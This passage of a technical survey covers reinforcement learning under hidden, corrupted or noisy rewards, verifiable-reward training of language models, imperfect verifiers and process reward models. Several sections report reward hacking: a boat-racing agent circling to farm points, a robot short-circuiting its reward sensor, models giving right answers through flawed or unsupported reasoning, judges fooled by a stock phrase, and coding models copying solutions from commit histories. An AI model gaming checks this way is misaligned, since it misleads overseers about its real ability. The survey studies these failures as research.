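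Two simple ways of handling blanks don't achieve this. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested them with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot gets 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At each step it can choose to see its reward, which subtracts another 0.2. The best policy is to water the plants without looking at the reward, but the robot has to look for a while to learn how.

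A robot that treated missing rewards as zeros kept paying for monitoring at every step, because watering a dry plant seemed to be worth 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it. A robot that skipped the missing rewards during training paid whenever it watered a plant, because it had learned about watering only from the steps it paid for. Mohammedalamen and Bowling instead trained a separate network to predict the reward from the visible cases, and used its predictions in place of the missing rewards. That robot soon stopped paying and earned the most reward.

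Hidden rewards also disrupt exploration. Many algorithms explore optimistically, treating anything untried as excellent until a reward shows otherwise. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large one at the far end. The agent can observe a coin's value only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with equally high estimates for both coins, so it takes the nearer one. Because the reward is hidden, the estimate stays high and the agent takes the same coin again. It never presses the button, because the penalty for doing so is already known.

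Parisi and colleagues instead periodically send the agent to the state and action it has tried least. They prove that the agent eventually finds the best policy if it can reach every state from every other, every reward is visible in some circumstances, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling classify problems in which some rewards are never visible. They consider all the reward functions that the agent could not tell apart however long it explored. A problem is solvable if some policy is optimal under all of them, and unsolvable otherwise. It is hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of them. If a supervisor goes home each evening, the problem may still be solvable, as long as every kind of task also comes up during the day. If the supervisor never visits the warehouse, the agent can't learn which actions are right there, and the problem is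 probably unsolvable. With no supervisor at all, the problem is hopeless, for the same reason that the inspector without feedback can't improve.

### The case for caution

An agent in an unsolvable problem must still act, and Kazemipour and colleagues argue that it should assume the worst about any reward it can never see. In their example, going up leads to some gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. No policy is best in both cases. But going up has the best guaranteed result, so a cautious agent takes the gold even if the chest is there.

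This argument depends on how much the designers care about the worst case. If hidden actions are usually harmless and occasionally very valuable, an agent that avoids them all could lose a lot. The agent also needs to know the worst possible reward.

A cautious agent may also become pessimistic too early and stop looking for a reward that it hasn't seen only because the reward is hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that alternates between episodes in which the agent searches for rewards it has never seen and episodes in which it acts on its pessimistic estimates. The searches become rarer over time. They prove a limit, proportional to 1/ρ, on the number of steps for which the agent's policy remains noticeably worse than the best cautious one, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that is visible at all. They also show, for a simpler problem, that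 no algorithm can do much better than this.

They tested the algorithm on a small grid containing a chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several squares whose rewards the agent could never see. The agent could turn monitoring on and off with a button, and lost 0.2 in reward for each step it was on. The algorithm learned to reach the chest while avoiding the squares with hidden rewards, even when monitoring revealed a reward only 5% of the time. Parisi and colleagues' earlier method kept returning to those squares because it had started with random guesses about their rewards and never saw anything that could correct them. Across 48 benchmark problems, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five.

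The hidden squares in the grid were worth −10, so caution was bound to help there. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the older method would have coped with unsolvable problems if it had started from pessimistic guesses. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn which rewards it will never see, but it doesn't help us decide whether caution is worth its drawbacks.

The proofs about solvable and unsolvable problems treat states as unrelated, but a neural network can predict similar rewards for similar states. Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this by monitoring only the left half of the robot's room. The problem is formally unsolvable because the robot's observations don't rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. The robot nevertheless watered the plants properly on both sides. They then added cacti, which carry a penalty for watering, only to the unmonitored half.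 The robot watered the cacti about as often as ordinary plants, although they looked different in its input.

In a third room, the robot could see the penalty for cacti, but the unmonitored half contained unfamiliar plants. To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. They trained their most cautious policy by repeatedly drawing ten of these models and preparing it for the one that predicted the worst result. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and to differ for new ones, so the policy becomes careful mainly where the robot lacks experience.

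An ordinary robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, though this varied a lot between runs. The cautious policy cut that by about 80%, while watering familiar plants in the same area 16% more often. These rates show that the robot held back, but not whether it was right to. The program represented an ordinary plant as 110, a cactus as 011 and the unfamiliar plant as 100. The ordinary robot probably watered the unfamiliar plant so often because that plant's code differs from the cactus's in every digit.

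### Rewards that are wrong

A monitored agent may see no reward, but any number it does see is true. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop this condition. In their model each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

Unlike ordinary noise, corruption in the reward can be the same every time. In one example, an agent learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored highly but lost every race. As with the hospital's fever readings, more practice would not have corrected the error.

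Everitt and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and let the class of possible worlds ℳ allow every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for any policy π, starting state s₀ and time t,

Reg(ℳ, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ max Reg(ℳ, π′, s₀, t)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Regret here is the gap in expected true return between the policy and the best policy for someone who knows which world it is, and Reg(ℳ, π, s₀, t) is the largest such gap over all the worlds in ℳ. The best policy can therefore do no better than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

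The proof uses the same idea as the two production lines. Every world has a mirror image in which each state's true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and behaves identically. A true return of G over t steps in the original world becomes t − G in the mirror image.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest true returns any policy could get in the original world. The best possible return in the mirror image is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. M − m is also the largest regret any policy could have in the original world, so choosing the original world where M − m is greatest gives the theorem.

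Everitt and colleagues illustrate the result with a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from its observations whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse. People dismiss the second possibility because they know what house robots are for, but the robot lacks that knowledge.

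### What it takes to detect a false reward

The theorem allows any kind of corruption, but it is usually reasonable to assume some limits. Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are known to be safe, such as those in the laboratory where engineers built the robot, and that at most q of the other states are corrupt. Even with these limits, and in convenient environments where the agent can go anywhere and stay there, the agent can still average a regret of 1 − 1/N per step, where N is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

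The same bound applies to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence for inferring the true reward. Suppose it explores all ten states and concludes that state 6 is probably the best. The same observations could come from a world in which state 6 is truly the worst and the state that looked worst is truly the best. Only two states need to be corrupt in that world, and the agent cannot find out whether it is in it.

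The agent can learn about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check a false report against. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states too, which they call decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and every reward is 0 or 1. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 or both be 1. If the agent can instead check both rewards from each state, and reads 0 for the first and 1 for the second both times, those must be the true values, because any others would require both states to be corrupt.

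More generally, they prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, which guarantees that most of the readings are correct. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. It could also receive careful human evaluations back in the laboratory, or learn from stories, which describe many situations and are available in many places. Watching a person is less reliable for this purpose, because a person's actions mostly provide information about nearby states.

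This helps correct errors that depend on where the agent is when it gets the information. But if every evaluator has the same mistaken belief about showers, asking in five rooms gives the same wrong answer each time. The same problem, discussed in a later section, arises with evaluators who see only part of what the agent did.

Without extra data, an agent can limit the damage from false rewards by quantilising, which means picking at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose at most 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that about 316 states clear a threshold of 0.968. Even if all 10 corrupt states are among them, the agent has about a 97% chance of picking an uncorrupted one. Everitt and colleagues' bound on its average regret is about 0.06, compared with nearly 1 for an agent that always takes the highest observed reward.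 The method depends on having many good states and few corrupt ones. If only two states have high observed rewards and one of them is corrupt, choosing at random between them doesn't help much.

### Working out the reward from people's reactions

An agent may also receive plenty of feedback without knowing which parts of it are favourable. A smart speaker could hear its owner sigh, laugh or repeat a question, but people show annoyance in different ways. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, study whether an agent can discover the reward behind such reactions when none of them are labelled.

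In each round the agent observes a context x, takes an action a and receives a feedback vector y, such as a sound recording. There is also a reward r, either 0 or 1, that it never sees. The agent learns two things together: a policy π and a decoder ψ, which turns feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues prove that this can work under three assumptions:

- The feedback contains information about the reward.
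- Given the reward, the feedback doesn't depend on the context or the action.
- Random actions usually earn a low reward.

Simply maximizing the decoded reward would fail, because a decoder could call every reaction a success. Xie and colleagues therefore maximize the difference in decoded reward between the agent's policy and one known to be bad, usually random choice. Under the independence assumption, this difference equals

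(V(π) − V(bad)) × Δψ

where V is a policy's true expected reward and Δψ is the decoder's average output when the reward is 1 minus its average output when the reward is 0. A policy that beats random choice gets a high score if the decoder is right. Unfortunately, two negatives also make a positive, so a terrible policy scores well with a decoder that reads every reaction backwards.

The assumption about random actions rules this out. With ten actions, only one of them right, random choice earns an average reward of 0.1. The best policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, and the worst policy with an inverted decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the agent can tell them apart. With two actions, random choice earns 0.5 and both pairs score 0.5. An agent that can only answer yes or no therefore can't use random choice as its bad policy, because it couldn't tell whether its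 owner sighs when pleased or when annoyed.

If the assumptions hold, the regret of Xie and colleagues' algorithm grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds. This is the same rate as for the inspector with expensive tests, and the reason is similar. The algorithm learns only from rounds it sets aside for random actions.

The independence assumption is the hardest to meet. Playing music makes a room louder whether or not anyone wanted music, so a decoder that had learned to associate noise with pleasure would favour playing more of it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the assumption so that feedback can depend on the action as well as the reward. It still can't depend on the context, which rules out an owner who reacts differently to the same success in the morning and at night. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach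 to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, keep the original assumption and train the decoder to satisfy it as closely as possible, by penalising any statistical link between the feedback and the context or action that the decoded reward doesn't explain. They report better results than earlier methods in several simulated problems. The penalty affects only the decoder, so a real person's reactions may still violate the assumption.

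Even a perfect decoder recovers only what the reactions reflect. If the owner smiles at good news and frowns at bad news, the speaker will learn to report good news, whether or not it is accurate.

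## Rewarding only a correct final result

Maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests seem to avoid both hidden and false rewards, because the agent sees a reward after every attempt and the reward is usually accurate. Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A program called the verifier scores each answer, running tests if the answer is code, and GRPO or a similar method uses the scores to train the model. Nobody has to rate the answers, so a model can practise on hundreds of thousands of problems.

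The verifier doesn't check how the model reached its answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. One is counterfeit and weighs too much or too little, and the model must work out the minimum number of weighings on a balance needed to find it. The model weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins and bases its deductions on which side is heavier. Those deductions are invalid because the two sides wouldn't balance even if every coin were genuine. Its answer of two weighings happens to be right, so it earns the full reward.

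### Why sound reasoning does better on average

Such accidents may not matter much if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of a model's answers to a question that rest on sound reasoning, meaning reasoning that is both accurate and complete. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right final answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The average reward is then

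μ = pα + (1 − p)β

With σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the mean GRPO advantages in a large group of answers are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the verifier never checks the reasoning.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a model's answers are soundly reasoned, and that answers are correct 90% of the time when the reasoning is sound and 20% of the time when it is flawed. Then μ is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49.

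| Reasoning | Final answer | Share of all answers | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 27% | +1.20 |
| Sound | Wrong | 3% | −0.83 |
| Flawed | Right | 14% | +1.20 |
| Flawed | Wrong | 56% | −0.83 |

The mean advantage is about +1.00 for sound reasoning and −0.43 for flawed reasoning, as the theorem predicts. But 34% of rewarded answers (14 of every 41) come from flawed reasoning, and they get the same +1.20 advantage as those from sound reasoning.

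The theorem also covers flawed reasoning only as a whole, not each flawed habit. Suppose the model occasionally assumes that a triangle is equilateral when a problem asks for the largest possible area, and that this gives the right answer 80% of the time. The habit's mean advantage is (0.80 − 0.41) / 0.49, or about +0.79, so training reinforces it nearly as strongly as sound reasoning. Training favours any habit that succeeds more often than the model's current average. On a problem the model solves only 5% of the time, it favours even a trick that works 10% of the time. Training would start to discourage the equilateral habit only after the model's overall success rate passed 80%, and by then the habit might be common.

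Wen and colleagues expect β, the chance that flawed reasoning reaches a right answer, to fall during training, which would widen the gap between sound and flawed reasoning. But β may rise instead, because training first removes the kinds of flawed reasoning that succeed least, leaving those that tend to produce right answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases can lead to right answers by coincidence and that training could then reinforce those biases.

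The proof also applies to properties other than soundness. If "sound" and "flawed" are replaced by "long" and "short", it shows that GRPO favours long answers whenever they are right more often than short ones. Wen and colleagues use this argument to explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, grew longer during training.

### What happened to the reasoning in practice

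Wen and colleagues also tested their claim, in response to a puzzle about RLVR. A trained model usually beats the original model when each gets one attempt per problem, but the original often catches up when both get hundreds of attempts and need only one success. Some researchers had concluded that training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's extra successes were right answers with bad reasoning, so they counted an attempt only if the reasoning was sound too. They had too many solutions to check by hand, so they had a small language model check each one several times.

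By this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its untrained version on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks. On another benchmark, which includes many physics problems, the trained model was no better.

They then repeated the training and tracked how the model's reasoning changed. Among right answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the first steps onward, as the theorem predicts, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but the judge still found flaws in the reasoning behind a substantial fraction of those right answers. On the harder questions, too, the success rate rose faster than the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

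Other studies have also found flawed reasoning behind many right answers. Ye and colleagues had the language model Claude check 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it found flaws in 26% of the right answers. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (October 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for right answers only, and four annotators sorted its unsound but successful solutions into six types. The most common flaw was skipping a necessary check, such as ruling out x = 0 before dividing by x. Other solutions relied on unproven assumptions, like the equilateral triangle, or on numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

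The strangest type was what Mang and colleagues call a miracle step, where the derivation breaks down or makes no sense and the correct result then appears without support. To find out where these results came from, they made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. Depending on the benchmark, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of the problems on which it had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% of those on which its solutions had other kinds of flaw.

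The model can evidently reach many answers without the reasoning it writes down. Mang and colleagues think it probably memorized some of them during its earlier training on large amounts of text, but they note that the evidence is only correlational. Rewarding correct answers reinforces the habit of bypassing the written reasoning, whatever its source.

These flaws make a large difference to measured ability. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the model found a right answer with sound reasoning for only 26.7% of problems. The pass rate was about 31 points higher when only the answer had to be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the reasoning, and its judgments agreed well with those of human experts. Mang and colleagues also gave stronger models 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. Of the right answers, 4 of GPT-5's 29 and 12 of o4-mini's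 25 rested on flawed reasoning. These figures don't show how often today's best models do the same, because the questions were chosen as likely to draw out flawed reasoning and newer models have since replaced both.

Answers can even improve while the reasoning gets worse. In *Prioritizing the Best* (April 2026), Jia, Zhang and Jiang trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images and tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of questions answered correctly with reasoning that supported the answer barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. In one case, the reasoning arrived at X = −11, but the model gave 10 as its final answer, which was correct.

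This measure rose to about 51% early in training, then fell back. Among all answers, right and wrong, the share whose reasoning contradicted or failed to support the answer rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The judge could read only text, so it sometimes misjudged multiple-choice questions whose options appeared in the image. This was true throughout training, so it can't easily explain such a steep rise.

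Jia and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues', but Wen and colleagues trained a larger model on text-only maths and looked for errors in the reasoning. Jia and colleagues checked only whether the reasoning matched the answer, and about 80% of their test questions were multiple-choice. The training data also matters, since the same model's inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4% when Jia and colleagues trained it on text-only arithmetic problems instead. Rewarding right answers therefore doesn't always damage reasoning, but it doesn't reliably prevent the damage either.

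### Guessing in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers much more likely. In March 2026, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, wrote the chance that flawed reasoning picks the right option as

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options and λ is how much of the choice is random guessing. The term s is the model's preference for the right option for reasons other than sound reasoning, for example because the wrong ones are obviously wrong.

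Suppose λ is 0.5, s is 0.6 and there are four options. Then β is 0.425, and with the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, 52% of rewarded answers would be flawed. Going from four options to ten reduces β to 0.35. If there are still four options but the wrong ones are more tempting, so that s falls to 0.3, β falls to 0.275.

Guo and colleagues also found that the quality of the wrong options matters. They cut the questions in a large benchmark to two options each, trained models on them and tested the models on ten-option questions. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% after training with the weakest wrong option, 46.7% with a random one and 47.0% with the strongest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%. Most of the benefit came from avoiding very weak options. The number of options mattered mainly when it differed between training and testing.

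Some developers discard multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open ones. Guo and colleagues instead have a model repeatedly replace weak wrong options with harder ones. This raised the average accuracy of two models across four medical benchmarks by about 3.2 points each, to 42.6% and 51.9%. Higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the reasoning became sounder.

### Rewarding sound reasoning as well

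Another approach is to include the reasoning in the reward. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, then trained a small model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 using that scheme. They used this score in place of the reward for a right answer. The share of AIME 2024 problems for which 1,024 attempts produced a soundly reasoned right answer rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. But errors that didn't affect the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more places for small mistakes.

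Even among solutions with the top score of 10, 17.6% had flawed reasoning. Gemini wrote the marking schemes and also judged the final results, though a human check found no sign that it favoured the new method. The experiment also can't separate the value of the marking schemes from that of learning from a much stronger model.

Jia and colleagues rank the right answers to a question. A judge reads them together and sorts them into tiers. Each answer gets a point for every answer in a lower tier and half a point for every other answer in its own tier. The method divides this score by the number of other right answers, then subtracts the group's average. If A comes first, B and C tie for second and D comes last, the adjustments are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Added to the reward of 1 for a right answer, they give totals of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Wrong answers still get 0, so a well-argued wrong answer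 can never score higher than a right one.

| Reward used in training | Right answers | Right answers with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Final answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Final answer and step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Final answer and a separate score for each solution | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Final answer and ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Ranking may have worked better than separate scores partly because it is more stable. When Jia and colleagues had the judge re-evaluate the same answers, the rewards from ranking varied 38% less than those from separate scores.

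Ye and colleagues keep the reward unchanged and choose which answers to train on. Their filter discards right answers with weak reasoning, using a model that scores individual steps (see the next section). In their test, it discarded half of the right answers and caught 66% of those with flawed reasoning, only 16 points more than discarding half at random would catch. The flawed share of the right answers that remained would have fallen from about 26% to about 18%. With the same amount of computation, the filter still improved results by almost two points over the methods they compared it with.

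### When the checker makes mistakes

All these methods replace a simple check with a model's judgement, and both are sometimes wrong. A checker's false-positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of right answers it rejects.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of checkers rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because the known answer is 1/3. In one set of maths training data, more than 38% of the answers such a checker rejected were right. Language-model judges are more flexible but easier to fool. Some popular ones accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

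If a checker's error rates are known, there is a way to correct for them on average. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let R̃ be the reward from the checker. A right answer gets an average reward of 1 − FN, and a wrong one gets FP. Both cases fit a single equation:

average of R̃ = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × R

Solving for R gives the corrected reward

R̂ = (R̃ − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

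If the checker's false positive rate (FP) is 0.1 and its false negative rate (FN) is 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The formula fails if FP and FN add up to 1, because the checker would then accept right and wrong answers equally often.

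The final-answer check can be seen as a noisy test for sound reasoning. In the 30% example, it accepts 20% of flawed solutions and rejects 10% of sound ones, so 1 − FP − FN is 0.7, the same as α − β. But the correction can't be used to identify which accepted solutions are flawed, because it gives them all the same number.

This also means that ordinary GRPO cancels the correction. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread removes any rescaling that treats all accepted answers alike and all rejected answers alike, so the final update is the same as without the correction. The algebra has a reassuring side as well. Before that normalisation, constant error rates shrink the average update, here to 70% of its proper size, without changing its direction. (A later section discusses random errors in the labels.)

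Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the normalisation. They also propose a second version, forward correction, that needs only FN. It gives accepted answers a weight of FN and rejected ones FN − 1. If FN is 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The weights average zero for right answers and less than zero for wrong ones, so training works by making wrong answers less likely.

During training, they estimate FN (the share of right answers that the checker rejects) by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the model rechecks 60 of the rejected ones and finds 10 right. That suggests about 100 of the 600 were right, so FN is about 100/500, or 20%. The calculation assumes that all 400 accepted answers were right and that the model's judgments are reliable.

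When Cai and colleagues deliberately added errors to the rewards, with FP at 10% and FN at 20%, both corrections brought results close to those from error-free rewards. With the errors of real checkers, the average scores on six maths benchmarks were:

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Model judge | Rule-based checker with rechecks | Rechecks and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
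| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The model judge did worse than the rule-based checker every time, and the Llama model trained with the judge did worse than the untrained one. Changing the reward when a recheck reversed a rejection helped only one of the four models, perhaps because the rechecks added false positives. Using the rechecks to estimate the false negative rate and then applying the forward correction gave the best average for all four.

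The reason the correction helped is less clear. The forward correction equals the checker's reward minus a constant, 1 − FN, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the average update. The corrected runs also skipped GRPO's normalisation, which may account for some of the improvement.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues made the checker reject 45% of right answers in some formats but only 5% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers in every format. Ordinary training reduced the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, whereas the two corrected versions raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Yet neither correction takes the format into account, so neither could have directly removed the bias against some formats.

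The corrections also differ in how sensitive they are to the estimated error rates. The first version did worse when Cai and colleagues overestimated the rates, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies the noise. Moderate errors in FN barely affected the forward version.

A bigger difficulty is that the rates can change as the model learns. If a judge tends to accept wrong answers that start with a certain phrase, training will make that phrase more common, and the false-positive rate will rise. An estimate of that rate from the start of training would then be much too low.

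### Faulty tests and copied solutions

Checking code with tests has similar problems, even in leading benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, people selected 500 problems from real software projects to make a more reliable version of the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, so they rejected many working programs.

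OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model had trouble with them, so the other 362 probably have fewer faults. Even if those had none, the faulty problems, about 82 of them, would make up 16% of the benchmark. Training on tasks with the same faults would penalise a model for working code and reward it for guessing what the original programmers had done.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were also broken. A separate audit of the full benchmark, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Some tests required a class to have the exact name the original programmers gave it, which a model could know only by guessing or by having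 seen the code.

A model can also pass a benchmark with work it did not do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The copied code is correct, so a better test of the code wouldn't catch the problem, which is how the model obtained it.

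Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it, and their choice can greatly change the result. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. A cheated attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly, so counting it as a success may overstate the model's ability, and counting it as a failure may understate it.

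## Scoring each step of a solution

A final-answer check can't penalise flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it gives every step the same credit. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced or adapted to output a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. Developers mainly use these scores to choose the best of N solutions written by a model (best-of-N selection) or as rewards in training.

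A PRM learns from steps that already have labels. If yₜ is the label of step t and rₜ is the PRM's score, training usually minimises

−Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

This moves each score towards the average label of similar steps, so the meaning of a score depends on where the labels came from.

### Correct steps and promising steps

A score of 0.9 can mean that a step is very likely correct, or that a model continuing from that step will probably reach the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use "process reward model" (PRM) only for models that give the first kind of score, and call those that give the second kind value models. Other researchers call both PRMs.

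Suppose the problem is to find the total cost of 12 boxes at $15 each plus $30 for delivery, and a solution contains the line 12 × 15 = 170. The line is wrong, but a model that rechecks its work may still reach the correct answer, $210. Conversely, in a hard competition problem, a correct substitution may lead to equations that the model can rarely solve, so the solution will probably fail.

The chance of success also depends on which model continues the solution. The line 12 × 15 = 170 is always wrong, but one model may still reach the right answer from it 90% of the time, and another only 10%.

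Written grading instructions can differ on whether a sensible step that leads to a dead end is an error. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first step that was incorrect or that made the right answer unreachable unless someone revised it, so such a step could count as an error. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) counts a step as good even if it leads in the wrong direction, as long as it is accurate and a logical thing to try.

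The two meanings also call for different ways of scoring a whole solution. If the scores are chances that each step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. But if they are chances of eventual success, and they rise from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and finally 1.0, their product is 0.24, even though the last score indicates that the solution succeeded. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained to predict success, while the product or the minimum worked better for those trained on judgements of correctness.

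### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of model-written solutions to competition maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. According to *StepWiser* (2025), this work was the first to show that a process reward model (PRM) could do much better at best-of-N selection than a model trained only on final results.

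Each solution needed about 11 judgements, which were so expensive to collect that Lightman and colleagues couldn't test their design choices at large scale. Many later datasets record only the position of the first error, because this takes less work and because it is often unclear whether later steps count as correct. For example, if a solution wrongly states that 12 × 15 = 170 and then calculates 170 + 30 = 200, the addition is right but the total is wrong.

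### Labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human graders with an automatic procedure. To label a step, a model takes the solution up to and including that step and writes N continuations. A program then compares their final answers with the known one. If K of them are right, there are two common ways to turn the count into a label:

soft label = K / N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

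*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains on soft labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) treats a partial solution as correct if any continuation succeeds, without accounting for false positives.

Suppose a model writes eight continuations from each of two steps. The first step contains an arithmetic error, which six of the eight continuations fix. The second step is correct but hard to continue from, so the model succeeds from there only 20% of the time.

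| Step | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip, repaired six times | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correct but hard | 0.2 on average | 0 in 17% of cases, otherwise 1 |

The 17% is 0.8⁸, the chance that all eight continuations fail. The soft label is much higher for the slip than for the correct step. The hard label is usually the same for both, and when it differs, it marks the correct step as wrong.

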